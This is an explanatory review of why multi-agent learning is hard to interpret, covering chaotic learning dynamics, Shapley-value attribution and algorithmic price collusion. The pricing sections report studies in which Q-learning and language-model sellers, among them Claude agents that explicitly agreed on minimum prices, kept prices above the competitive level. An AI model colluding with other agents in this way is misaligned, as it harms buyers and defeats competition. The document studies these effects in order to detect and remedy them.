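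Hidden causes can also make agents seem to influence each other when they do not. If robots 1 and 2 both stop at a warning light that is missing from the log, one may appear to be following the other. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) introduced a measure for effects that pass through other agents, but it leaves hidden common causes to future work. The problem is manageable in a simulator, because developers can record the whole state. It is more serious for robots in a real building, or for an auditor who receives only the logs a company chose to keep.

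Agents may influence one another during training without exchanging messages. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that even sharing network weights between agents, a common practice, can count as a form of communication. If robot 1 learns to avoid a corner and robot 2 uses the same weights, robot 2 may avoid the corner without having been near it. We could not then explain robot 2's behaviour from its own experience.

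### A different seed, a different outcome

Suppose both agents at the door are learning. At the start, agent 1 goes 50 per cent of the time and agent 2 goes 49 per cent of the time, a difference that could come from the random seed. Each agent changes how often it goes in proportion to how much better or worse going is than waiting. Going is worth −1.94 to agent 1 and −2 to agent 2, so both learn to go less often, agent 2 slightly faster. Once agent 2 goes less than one time in six, going becomes worthwhile for agent 1. Agent 1 then goes more often, which makes going worse for agent 2. In the end, agent 1 always goes and agent 2 always waits. If the starting values were swapped, agent 2 would always go and agent 1 would always wait.

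As with the choice of lever in the lever game, "agent 2 is the cautious one" is true of only one of the two runs. Total reward doesn't distinguish them, since one agent earns 1 and the other 0 in each run. Veronese and colleagues similarly point out that a single agent's policy can change considerably while its return stays the same.

Sanders and colleagues found this dependence on the starting point in much larger games. When the players' interests were broadly aligned and the players had long memories, learning could end at any of several stable outcomes, depending on the starting strategies. This happened under a wider range of conditions as the number of players grew. The learning in these games has no randomness, so the starting strategies play the same role as the random seed in training a network.

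Researchers who repeat the training with different seeds and explain only what recurs may miss a harmful habit, which is a serious drawback for safety. If the habit develops in one run out of twenty, the chance that it appears in any of three runs is only about 14 per cent.

### Learning that never settles

Researchers can often explain a single agent's habit by showing that it earns the most reward. This assumes that learning has stopped, or nearly stopped, changing the agent's behaviour. To find out when this happens, researchers treat learning as a dynamical system, in which the agents' current strategies determine how those strategies change next.

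The standard model is the replicator equation. Let xᵢ be the probability with which player 1 chooses move i, and yⱼ the probability with which player 2 chooses move j. The matrices A and B contain the two players' payoffs. Then

ẋᵢ = xᵢ[(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay]

ẏⱼ = yⱼ[(Bx)ⱼ − y·Bx]

A dot over a letter means its rate of change. (Ay)ᵢ is the average payoff of move i against player 2's current strategy, and x·Ay is player 1's average payoff over all its moves. A move that does better than average becomes more frequent at a rate proportional to how frequent it already is. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, explain that under plausible assumptions, reinforcement learning follows these equations if each learning step is very small.

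In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the coins match and loses one if they differ. If x and y are the probabilities that players 1 and 2 show heads, the equations become

ẋ = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

ẏ = −2y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

Suppose player 1 starts by showing heads 50 per cent of the time and player 2 starts at 80 per cent. Player 1 gains by showing heads more often and rises to 80 per cent. Meanwhile, player 2 starts losing and shows tails more often, so it falls to 50 and then 20 per cent heads. Player 1 then shifts towards tails too, player 2 shifts back towards heads, and both eventually return to where they started. If x and y are the two players' probabilities of showing heads, the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays at its initial value of 0.04, so the players circle the equilibrium at 50 per cent without converging to it.

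If player 1 shows heads 80 per cent of the time at a given checkpoint, the reason is that player 2 has recently been showing heads too often. The rules do not favour heads, so they cannot explain it. Play circles when the learning steps are very small, but larger steps can also fail to reach equilibrium. *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, a 2019 paper, cites proofs that a widely used learning rule with larger steps moves away from such an equilibrium. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* proves that for some games no learning dynamics can be relied on to reach equilibrium.

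Cycles are easy to predict, but Sato and colleagues found that learning can become chaotic when players have three moves instead of two. In their version of rock-paper-scissors, player 1 receives a small bonus ε in every tie, at player 2's expense. With ε = 0, all the simulated paths were regular. With ε = 0.25, three of the five starting points for which they report detailed measurements led to chaos, and with ε = 0.5, four did. The starting points differed only in how player 1 divided half of its choices between paper and scissors. With ε = 0.25, raising player 1's starting share of paper from 3 to 4 per cent changed the path from chaotic to regular.

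Chaos here means that tiny differences grow exponentially. If two starting points are a very small distance d apart, the distance after time t is roughly

d · e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. The largest value that Sato and colleagues report for ε = 0.25 is 0.049, which means that an error grows tenfold about every 47 units of time.

Chaos is easier to find with more players. *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (Griffin, Semonsen and Belmonte, 2020) shows that ordinary rock-paper-scissors, without any bonus, is not chaotic with two learners but becomes chaotic with three, all linked to one another. More moves have a similar effect. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) gave two players 50 moves each and drew the payoffs at random. Each player kept a running score for every move, adding its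 payoff against the opponent's current strategy and gradually discounting older payoffs. Players were more likely to choose moves with higher scores.

Learning tended to settle when players forgot quickly and one player's gain was nearly the other's loss. With long memories and less strictly opposed interests, it often cycled or became chaotic. In the most irregular cases, a move could be almost certain for a while and then have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷². Sanders and colleagues extended the model to more players and found that, if the players' interests conflict, the range of conditions that produce chaos grows with the number of players, roughly as the square root of that number when it is large.

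All these results come from payoff tables, and most of the larger games had random payoffs, whereas real tasks have some structure. The players also respond to exact averages, while neural networks learn from noisy samples. *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (2018) comes somewhat closer to practice by analysing three standard learning algorithms in a version of matching pennies with two states. The largest Lyapunov exponent varied with the discount factor and was clearly negative in some settings, so learning was not chaotic in those settings. These results are therefore not enough to conclude that training a group of neural networks is usually chaotic.

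### What chaos rules out

If training is chaotic, nobody can forecast far ahead which strategies the agents will have. In the rock-paper-scissors example, where λ = 0.049, an error of one part in a million in the measured strategies grows as large as the strategies themselves after about 280 units of time. Measuring a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast only to about 420.

Explaining the path afterwards is a different task because errors do not build up. The explanation of each step starts from the record, not from the previous calculation. At each recorded moment, the equations show why a move was becoming more frequent. For example, player 1 played more paper because player 2 was playing a lot of rock. But the checkpoints must be close enough together. If they are 1,000 units apart, no calculation will reliably reconstruct what happened between them.

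Chaos also allows short-range warnings. An observer who knows the strategies to one part in a million still knows them to one part in 100,000 after 47 time units, which may be long enough to stop a training run. The observer does not need to know the learning rule in advance. *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) recovered the dynamics of the chaotic game with ε = 0.25 from limited data, and the recovered system produced patterns almost indistinguishable from the true ones.

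This method may not carry over to large games. Galla and Farmer argue that if chaos involves many independent directions of movement, an observer cannot predict what comes next from any reasonable amount of past data. Sato and colleagues put the limit at about five dimensions, and a game between two players with 50 moves each has 98. The limit applies to observers who must infer the rule from the agents' behaviour. A developer who has the agents' policies, rewards and learning algorithm can compute the next step, so chaos is a greater obstacle for an outside auditor who is following the training. It is no obstacle for an auditor who inspects the agents after they stop learning, because their strategies no longer change.

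### What is easier about a group

Some features of groups make them easier to explain, and part of the difficulty may be temporary. Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues attribute the lack of research on interpreting groups partly to a shortage of tools.

One advantage of a group is that people can record the information agents pass to each other, and can read it if the agents use ordinary language. Inside a single network, information moves from layer to layer as long lists of numbers. Poupart and colleagues say it is harder to decode messages in a code that the agents developed during training, and suggest changing those messages and observing the effect. The same test is useful for readable messages, since a clear message may have no influence on the agent that receives it. Agents can also coordinate without messages, as they do at the door by watching each other's position.

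Another advantage is that people can swap one agent and keep the others. In the doorway example, a developer who saved both agents before and after agent 2 became hastier can test all four pairings. The old agent 1, which goes, earns 0.4 with the old agent 2 and −0.8 with the new one. The new agent 1, which waits, earns 0 with either. These results trace agent 1's switch from going to waiting to the change in agent 2, which inspecting agent 1's network alone could not do. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues used the same technique when they paired peaceful with aggressive apple gatherers. Doing something comparable with parts of a single network is hard because the parts rarely work when separated. However, swapped agents have never trained together, so a poor result may reflect unfamiliarity rather than the habit being studied.

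Agents are also easy to compare with each other. Veronese and colleagues translate policies into logical rules and measure how much two sets of rules differ in their wording and in what they imply. They tested this on a cooperative warehouse task and on one with an adversary, and report that it revealed coordination and specialisation among the agents. But the rules can use only features and actions that a person has defined beforehand, so the comparison may miss differences that those terms don't describe.

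One objection is that large groups can follow simple laws even when their members behave unpredictably. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a very large population that repeatedly chooses between two routes. Let f be the share of the population on the first route, and let the cost per traveller be 0.7f on that route and 0.3(1 − f) on the other. The equilibrium is f = 0.3, where the costs are equal. All agents move towards the route with the lower cost, but at different speeds. The population settles at the equilibrium if they learn slowly, but its behaviour becomes chaotic if they all learn fast enough. Even then, the average of f over time converges to 0.3, whatever the agents' initial strategies and learning speeds. In a simulation with 999 types of agent, the average costs of the two routes came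 close to their predicted value within 75 rounds, while the strategies of the individual types changed erratically.

Someone who only needs the average traffic on each route can therefore ignore the individual agents. Unfortunately, the harm in this example does not appear in that average. The population's total cost in a round is proportional to

0.7f² + 0.3(1 − f)² = 0.21 + (f − 0.3)²

At equilibrium this equals 0.21. If f alternates between 0.1 and 0.5, its average is still 0.3, but the total cost is 0.25 in every round, which is 19 per cent higher. Bielawski and colleagues prove that instability always raises the average cost above its equilibrium value. Detecting this harm requires measuring how much f fluctuates, which is still far easier than explaining every agent. Preventing it may be easier too, since a designer can keep the population stable by making all the agents learn slowly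 enough, without a record of how any of them changed.

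## A worked case of harmful learning, pricing agents that keep prices high

In the route example, a designer can limit the harm by making the agents learn slowly. Pricing programs are a harder case because the same high price can have different causes, and a remedy for one may not fix another. Each seller may have learned that its rival answers a price cut with a price war. Or the sellers may have stopped experimenting before they found that a cut would raise their profits. If the sellers are language models, they may avoid price wars because of something in their training text.

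### The Bertrand game

In a Bertrand game, sellers set their prices at the same time and buyers then decide where to buy. If the game is repeated, sellers can respond to what the others charged before. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied a repeated game between two sellers whose products differ slightly, so the cheaper seller attracts more buyers but not all of them. Each unit costs 1 to make. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, seller 1 sells

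q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

and earns (p₁ − 1)q₁. The 1 at the end of the denominator stands for people who buy from neither seller.

In the equilibrium of a single round, both sellers charge 1.473, the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.925. Each seller earns 0.2229 per period at the competitive price and 0.3375 at the monopoly price. But if one seller charges 1.925, the other can earn about 0.41 by charging 1.66, which leaves the first with about 0.20. A seller will therefore undercut if it values only the current period, but may not if it also values later periods and expects retaliation. Suppose the rival would respond to a cut by charging the competitive price forever. The seller that cut its price would then earn 0.07 more in the first period and 0.11 less in every later one, so the cut is profitable only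 if the discount factor γ is below about 0.4, and Calvano and colleagues used 0.95.

To place an outcome between competition and monopoly, they calculated the profit gain

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

which is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. If both sellers charge 1.78, each earns 0.3230 and Δ is 0.87. The same calculation with prices instead of profits gives only 0.68, because profits change little near the monopoly price. Some later studies use the price version, so their figures look lower for the same behaviour.

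### What the sellers learned

Each seller was a Q-learning program. Such a program keeps a table with a row for every state and a column for every action, and each cell holds an estimate of the return from taking that action in that state. Here the state was the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices between 1.43 and 1.97, there were 225 states and 3,375 cells. When a seller charged price a in state s and arrived in state s′, it updated one cell:

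Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[profit + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α determines how much weight the new experience gets, and the maximum runs over all prices a′ that the seller could charge next. The maximum term lets a seller learn that a price cut today leads to a state in which it will earn less tomorrow. The sellers did not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate.

At first the sellers chose prices at random. The probability of a random price then fell as e^(−βt), where t is the number of periods. In the version that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, with α = 0.15 and β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, this probability was 67 per cent after 100,000 periods and below 2 per cent after a million. A run ended once both sellers' preferred prices in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 periods.

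The average profit gain over 1,000 runs was 85 per cent, and it stayed between 70 and 90 per cent across 10,000 combinations of α and β. Both sellers ended up charging the same constant price in 28 per cent of runs and different constant prices in 37 per cent. In the rest, prices cycled. The average gain fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four. The gain was 70 per cent with a grid of 100 prices, and below 60 per cent when a competitor entered and left the market at random.

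The results of two further variations fit the idea that the prospect of retaliation keeps prices up. Sellers without memory, which cannot respond to a price cut, made only modest gains. Sellers with γ = 0.35 gained 16 per cent, most of which may be due to the price grid, since it does not contain the exact competitive price. However, the gain rose slightly when the researchers lowered γ further, which retaliation cannot explain. They suspect that a lower γ also changes how fast the sellers effectively learn.

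### The forced price cut

To test whether undercutting was profitable, the researchers took pairs of sellers that had finished learning and forced one to charge, for a single period, the price that would maximise its profit in that period given the other's price. Both sellers then went back to following their learned rules. The other seller cut its price in the next period, and both gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. In one example, the price before the cut was 1.78, and the other seller responded by dropping to about 1.54. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the cut reduced the discounted profit of the seller that made it.

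After a small forced price cut, both sellers set even lower prices before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues regard this overshooting as evidence of punishment, because a system that mechanically drifts back to its resting point should not first move further away. Harsher responses also went with higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76 across the combinations of α and β.

The test is a good example of how to explain joint behaviour by intervening. A learned threat and a missed opportunity both lead to high prices in ordinary play, but they lead to different behaviour after a price cut. The researchers therefore changed one seller's action to a price cut, let the other seller respond according to its policy instead of holding it to its recorded prices, and measured whether the cut was profitable. They needed only the trained sellers, not a record of their training. But the test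 covers only brief price cuts, and a response that looks like punishment is evidence of a learned threat only if the sellers would not respond the same way for some other reason.

### A learned threat or a missed opportunity

In later work, Calvano and colleagues distinguished genuine from spurious collusion. As *Learning to Charge More* (2025) summarises the distinction, collusion is genuine if a scheme of rewards and punishments sustains the high prices, and spurious if the sellers have merely failed to discover that undercutting would be profitable.

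High prices can arise in the second way. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reviews several examples. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes studied short-sighted sellers and found that prices fell to the competitive level if the sellers updated their estimates for every possible price after each period, not just for the price they had charged. Hansen and colleagues obtained high prices from algorithms that cannot punish anyone. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) also cites a finding that Q-learning sellers do not collude if they explore enough. But none of this proves that a missed opportunity causes high prices when sellers have memory and value the future, as the original sellers did.

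Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore returned to the original game and trained 1,024 pairs of sellers. The forced price cut had the same effect as before. The other seller lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent. They then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the other seller also responded by lowering its price, to about 1.51 on average, before both returned to their old prices. Epivent and Lambin had already found that price rises could set off price wars like these. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that a rule of punishing every departure from the usual prices would explain this, but punishing price rises would be a strange way to protect high prices.

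The return to the old prices was also weak evidence. Once learning stops, the two tables determine the next pair of prices from the current one. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of trained tables, all 225 possible starting points led to the same final prices or the same cycle, so prices would return after any disturbance. With tables of random numbers, prices still returned in 70 per cent of trials, although they took 14 periods on average, compared with 5 for the trained tables. Calvano and colleagues had reported much the same property in 92 per cent of their runs and interpreted it as an ability to restart cooperation, but it is compatible with both explanations.

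Whether some other price cut would have been profitable matters more for the dispute. For each seller, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible long-term response to its partner's fixed rule. This response would have earned the seller 17.5 per cent more on average, and both sellers were already responding as well as possible in only one pair. A single cut followed by a return to the old rule loses money, but the sellers had not found the profitable plans, which take account of the partner's reaction and keep adjusting.

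This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who reported that in about half of their runs each seller was playing a best response to the other. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the earlier procedure as checking only whether a seller could gain by departing once from its usual prices and then resuming its own rule. If they are right, both findings can be true. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also trained their sellers differently, for a fixed two million periods with regular restarts. When they retrained five pairs until these met Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, the missed profit was 10.4 per cent. The opportunity therefore did not disappear with longer training, though five pairs is a small sample.

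The low price after a disturbance may also be partly left over from early training. Calvano and colleagues filled the initial table with the value of each price against a rival that chooses at random. By those values, the best price in every state is about 1.58, not far above the 1.54 that they interpret as punishment. Random exploration updated each cell about 20 times on average, so the initial values had almost no weight by the end. But many of these updates happened while the rival was still choosing mostly at random, so they would have pushed the estimates towards values similar to the initial ones.

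Other learning programs have developed rules that look more like a threat. Banerjee (2023), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, trained sellers with neural networks in the same market. When a rival dropped its price by two steps of the price grid and kept it there for five periods, the trained seller lowered its own by about 0.7 steps. When the rival raised its price by two steps, the seller followed by about 1.3. These sellers charged 1.65 on average, 38 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. However, Banerjee gave the sellers the direction and duration of the rival's last move as input, and had them choose among moves such as undercutting, matching or following the rival upwards. The experiment therefore shows that programs can learn to punish selectively, but not that they would do so without this help. In *Delegate Pricing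 Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), a Q-learning program trained against other algorithms settled on a rule that punishes a deviation for exactly one period.

The people who deploy such programs also have little reason to correct a lack of exploration. Conjeaud's *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) analyses a game in which two players choose how much their Q-learning programs explore. In every equilibrium, both players earn more than they would under competition. In the paper's simulations, the players tended to choose more exploration than was good for their joint profit, but profits stayed above the competitive level.

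As in the lever game, the sellers settle on a convention that new partners don't share, so what they learn works mostly within the original pair. Calvano and colleagues matched trained sellers with new partners and let them continue learning without random exploration. The profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the same test with learning switched off, and the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

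On this evidence, neither explanation is sufficient by itself. The sellers respond to a short price cut in a way that makes it unprofitable, but they respond to a price rise in the same way. Their response also would not stop a seller that had found the best plan, so prices stay high partly because no seller has found it.

### Learners that cannot keep prices high

Some learning programs cannot end up in this situation. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) proves this for programs that learn to avoid actions that do consistently worse than some other action. An action a is δ-dominated if another action a′ would have earned strictly more in all but a fraction δ of the rounds so far. With δ = 0.01, for example, a′ must have been better in at least 99% of rounds. A program avoids domination if, for any ε > 0, there is some δ > 0 for which it plays δ-dominated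 actions in at most a fraction ε of rounds in the long run.

The proof eliminates prices one group at a time. In the market described above, even if the rival charges the highest possible price of 1.97, the best reply for a single period is about 1.68. Every price above 1.70 therefore earns less in that period than 1.70 does, whatever the rival charges, and both programs learn to avoid those prices. Once neither seller charges more than 1.70, the best reply to any remaining price is at most about 1.57, so the programs learn to avoid prices above 1.58 for the same reason. Repeating this step, and eliminating prices that are too low in a similar way, leaves only prices close to the competitive one. In the long run, the share of rounds in which both sellers charge a price within two grid steps of the competitive price approaches 100 per cent.

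The theorem covers several common learning methods, including programs that always choose the best response to the rival's past behaviour. It also covers versions of these methods with a finite memory, in which a separate copy of the program learns for each recent history, so memory alone is not enough for collusion. The theorem does not cover Q-learning, which adds the estimated value of the next state to the current profit and so can keep charging a price that is inferior in nearly every round. A short-sighted program that stops exploring too early can also fall outside the theorem if it never discovers which price would have been better.

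The pricing result applies only when two sellers with equal costs and equally attractive products both use programs of this kind, and when the grid contains prices on both sides of the competitive one. It guarantees that prices will fall in the long run, but not by any particular date. Domination avoidance also cannot be replaced with the better-known requirement that a program have no external regret, which means that in the long run it does at least as well as it would have done by always playing any one fixed action. Nisan and Zerah prove that programs can meet this requirement and still keep prices arbitrarily high, in a market where buyers have to buy from one of the two sellers. They also acknowledge that sufficiently clever programs will fail to meet the domination-avoidance condition, because they give up short-term profit for long-term gain.

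### Language models as sellers

Q-learning sellers need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn, so a real shop is unlikely to use them as they are. Language models do not have this disadvantage. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put them into the same repeated game. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that they claim to have been the first to do so experimentally. Each model received instructions in everyday language to maximise its firm's long-term profit. The instructions did not mention retaliation or say that the competitor was a computer program. Each model saw all past prices and its own sales, but not the demand formula, and could not send messages.

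Two such sellers quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. Small changes to the instructions made a considerable difference. When the instructions repeated that the seller should focus on long-term profit, profits came close to the monopoly level. When they mentioned instead that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. In a later version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that the results also held for GPT-5.2 and when the two firms used different pricing algorithms.

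Fish and colleagues also tested whether the models' written reasoning influenced their prices. The models wrote down their reasoning before setting a price, and they emphasised the danger of price wars more often under the instructions that produced higher prices. The researchers reset a simulation to an earlier point, replaced the model's reasoning with a passage from another session that advised avoiding a price war, and let the model continue. It then set substantially higher prices. Passages about undercutting had the opposite effect. This is the same kind of test as the forced price cut, except that the researchers changed a text instead of a price. The result supports concern about price wars as one cause of the high prices, but Fish and colleagues leave open what in a model's training produces that concern.

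A statistical analysis of past prices also suggested that each model responded to low prices with low prices and to high prices with high ones, and that this effect gradually weakened. But the analysis used prices from ordinary play, and the Q-learning experience shows that it is easy to mistake another pattern for a punishment scheme.

Later experiments found different effects from instructing agents not to collude. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* found that language models acting as sellers could drift into tacit collusion without an explicit channel for coordination. Warnings against collusion were often insufficient when nothing in the market enforced them. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports a much stronger effect. Two patient sellers running on GPT-5-mini charged 57 per cent above the competitive level, but 29 per cent below it after being instructed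 to avoid tacit collusion. The instruction, which did not say how to avoid collusion, evidently stopped the high prices but did not produce ordinary competition, since two sellers that maximise profit would not normally go so low.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) studies how its Claude models behave in groups. In its pricing experiment, three to eight agents sold goods that each bought at the same wholesale price of 10, and each was supposed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny, using a public board that showed all the listings.

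When the agents had a private channel, their messages show a good deal about how they arrived at their prices. Without the channel, the cause is much less clear. Anthropic presents the result as an example of similar agents tending to act alike, so that competition disappears. That may be correct, since copies of one model with the same costs and information may well arrive at the same price. But each agent may also have followed the prices on the board, or kept its price up because it expected a cut to start a price war. Anthropic reports no experiment that separates these possibilities, and does not give the number of runs or the level at which prices settled. The level matters because sellers with equal costs can also charge equal prices when they compete.

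Fairly simple experiments could narrow this down. If different models stop matching while copies of one model continue, similarity is probably important. Fish and colleagues found high prices even between different algorithms, so similarity can't be necessary for high prices in general, though it may be for exact matching. Delaying the information on the board would test whether the agents follow each other. Forcing one agent to cut its price would show whether the others retaliate and whether the cut is profitable. A record of learning in the market wouldn't be much use in any of these experiments, because the models bring most of their behaviour from earlier training.

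### Which remedy for which cause

If sellers keep prices high because they expect punishment, the remedy is to make punishment less effective. Banerjee tested a mechanism that collects commitments from buyers and reserves them for a limited time for a seller that undercuts the recent price by enough. The seller keeps these customers even if its rival retaliates. The sellers could not observe the mechanism and had no new actions, but those that trained with it learned to charge 6.2 per cent more than the competitive price, compared with 11.8 per cent without it. This closed about 47 per cent of the gap to the competitive price, or 36 per cent when the sellers had different costs. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) likewise proposes to detect and dismantle the punishment instead of acting on prices directly. It assumes that colluding Q-learning sellers have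 in effect learned a punishment scheme, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso dispute.

Protecting a seller from retaliation does little good if it never tries the price cut that would raise its profit. Such sellers need to learn more about the prices they are not charging, either by exploring for longer or by updating their estimates for all prices after each period, as in the work of Asker and colleagues. Conjeaud's result suggests that firms will not explore enough voluntarily, so someone else would have to require them to. A regulator with copies of the finished programs could also calculate the best response to each, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did, to measure how much profit the sellers are missing.

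When high prices depend on a convention between two particular sellers, rematching them with new partners disrupts the convention. The effect may be temporary, because the sellers that Calvano and colleagues rematched soon learned to cooperate again. A regulator would need to disturb the market repeatedly, or stop the programs from learning after each change.

Programs that avoid dominated actions would not be able to sustain a threat, and they would not keep overlooking a better price. But a firm that expects to earn more with a far-sighted program has no reason to adopt one that is provably unable to collude. The theorem is therefore most useful as a basis for rules about which programs firms may use, and they would have to cover every seller in the market.

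For language models, the remedy depends on what causes the high prices, which researchers have not yet established. If the cause is the instructions, a firm can change them, but it should test the new ones in the market where it will use them, because results on warnings conflict. If the cause is a concern about price wars from earlier training, the model's developer is better placed than the seller to change it. Closing private channels prevents explicit agreements about minimum prices, but in Anthropic's experiment a public price list was enough for the agents to match each other's prices. Hiding that list could stop the matching, but would also make it harder for buyers to find the cheapest seller.

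## Attributing a group's result to its members

When two sellers keep prices high, a regulator can force one of them to cut its price and watch how the other responds. With ten or twenty agents, the regulator may first have to find out which agents affect the result. Some methods remove agents from the group and measure how the result changes. Failure tracing instead looks for the agent where a failure began and follows its spread.

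### The Shapley value

Suppose three robots, A, B and C, work in the storeroom. Only A can grip the left end of the box, while B and C can both grip the right end. The team receives a reward of 10 if A works with B, with C or with both, and every other combination receives 0. Removing A from the full team lowers the reward by 10. Removing only B or only C changes nothing, because the other can still grip the right end. By this calculation B and C contribute nothing, although A cannot lift the box without one of them.

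The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this problem by averaging what an agent adds over all orders in which the group could be assembled. Let v(S) be the result that a coalition S, which is any subset of the n agents, achieves by itself. Agent i's share is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not include i, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

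Three robots can arrive in six orders. A adds 10 in the four orders where it arrives second or third, because B or C is already there. Its share is therefore 40/6, or 6.67. B adds 10 only in the order A, B, C, and C only in the order A, C, B, so each has a share of 10/6, or 1.67. The shares add up to 10 because Shapley values always add up to the full group's result minus the empty group's. Agents that add the same amount to every coalition receive equal shares, and an agent that never changes the result receives 0.

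This is a reasonable way to divide a bonus, but it can mislead someone who wants to prevent harm. If the 10 is damage instead of reward, removing A would prevent all of it and removing B would prevent none, but someone who saw B's share might expect removing B to prevent a sixth. The simpler calculation is more useful to a developer who can remove only one robot.

### What takes the place of a missing agent

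An agent usually can't be removed entirely from a running system. The robot's body is still in the storeroom and the other robots still observe it, so something has to choose its actions. The replacement can do nothing, act at random, choose each action as often as the original does on average while ignoring what it observes, or follow another agent's policy.

The choice of stand-in changes what an agent's share measures. With an idle stand-in, the share measures what the agent's activity adds. With a random one, it measures how much better the agent is than chance. With an average one, it measures how much it helps that the agent responds to its situation. With a replacement agent, it measures how much better the original agent is than the replacement.

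A's share of 6.67 and the shares of 1.67 each for B and C assume that missing robots stand idle. Suppose instead that missing robots move at random, and a randomly moving robot in place of B or C knocks the box out of the others' hands half the time. A and B then earn 5 on average without C, as do A and C without B. The full team still earns 10, and all other coalitions still earn 0. A's share falls to 5 and B's and C's each rise to 2.5, although the three robots haven't changed. If an equally good robot replaced every missing one, every coalition would earn 10 and all the shares would be 0.

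*Collective eXplainable AI* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2021) compared three kinds of stand-in for a missing agent in Harvest, a game in which six agents collect apples from trees that stop producing if stripped bare. The stand-ins did nothing, acted at random or copied the actions of a randomly chosen teammate. Each agent's calculated share of the team's score differed by an average of 73.1 points between the idle and copying stand-ins. The team earned about 450 points, or 75 per agent, so the difference was about as large as an average share.

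The researchers prefer idle stand-ins where the environment allows them, because stand-ins that act randomly damage trees or bump into the edge of the map. This is sensible in an open orchard, but in the doorway example an idle agent could block the door for the whole run. The method would then credit the original agent just for getting out of the way.

Researchers can also remove an agent for only part of a run. *MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) trains a second network for each agent that decides at every step whether the agent follows its policy or acts at random. The aim is to randomise as many steps as possible without changing the reward, so that the steps left untouched are the ones that matter. This shows when an agent was important, which a single share of the credit for the whole run cannot show.

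In all these calculations, the remaining agents keep the policies they learned with the missing agent. That agent's share therefore doesn't predict what the others would have achieved if they had trained without it.

### Sampling, and what the shares reveal

A group of n agents has 2ⁿ coalitions, counting the empty one, which is 8 for three agents, 1,024 for ten and more than a billion for thirty. Most environments also involve chance, so each coalition needs many runs. For larger groups, researchers therefore estimate the shares from a random sample of coalitions. They draw a coalition that includes agent i, run the system once with i and once with a stand-in for i, record the difference in reward, and average over many draws.

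In the storeroom, B contributes 10 with probability one in six when the order is drawn at random, and 0 otherwise. The typical error in B's estimated share is about 0.37 after 100 draws and 0.04 after 10,000, so each further decimal place requires a hundred times as many draws. Heuillet and colleagues needed about ten hours on a six-core desktop processor to make 1,000 draws for each of five agents in Harvest.

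One test compared estimates of each predator's share with exact values in a game in which three predators chase a faster prey. When all the predators were equally fast, the estimates were off by 5 per cent on average. When their speeds were 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0, the error was about 8 per cent for the two faster predators and 53 per cent for the slowest, mainly because its share was close to zero.

Faster predators had larger shares, and ranking the predators by share gave the same order as ranking them by number of catches. This is only a modest test, since one can count catches without calculating Shapley values. The method would be more useful for finding a predator that rarely catches the prey but drives it towards the others, and the experiment did not test that.

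The result in Harvest is more informative. One of the six agents had a share close to zero, and the researchers saw it wandering about during the game without picking apples. When they removed this agent from the environment, the team's reward stayed at about 450, as expected from its share.

Heuillet and colleagues also calculated shares for checkpoints saved every 1,000 episodes during training. After 2,000 episodes, rewards had become less equal, and they used the shares to trace this to one agent that was contributing little. The shares require only the team's total reward, whereas a direct measure of equality requires each agent's reward. Shares can therefore help to monitor training when the agents have only a common reward, though they would not show why an agent fell behind.

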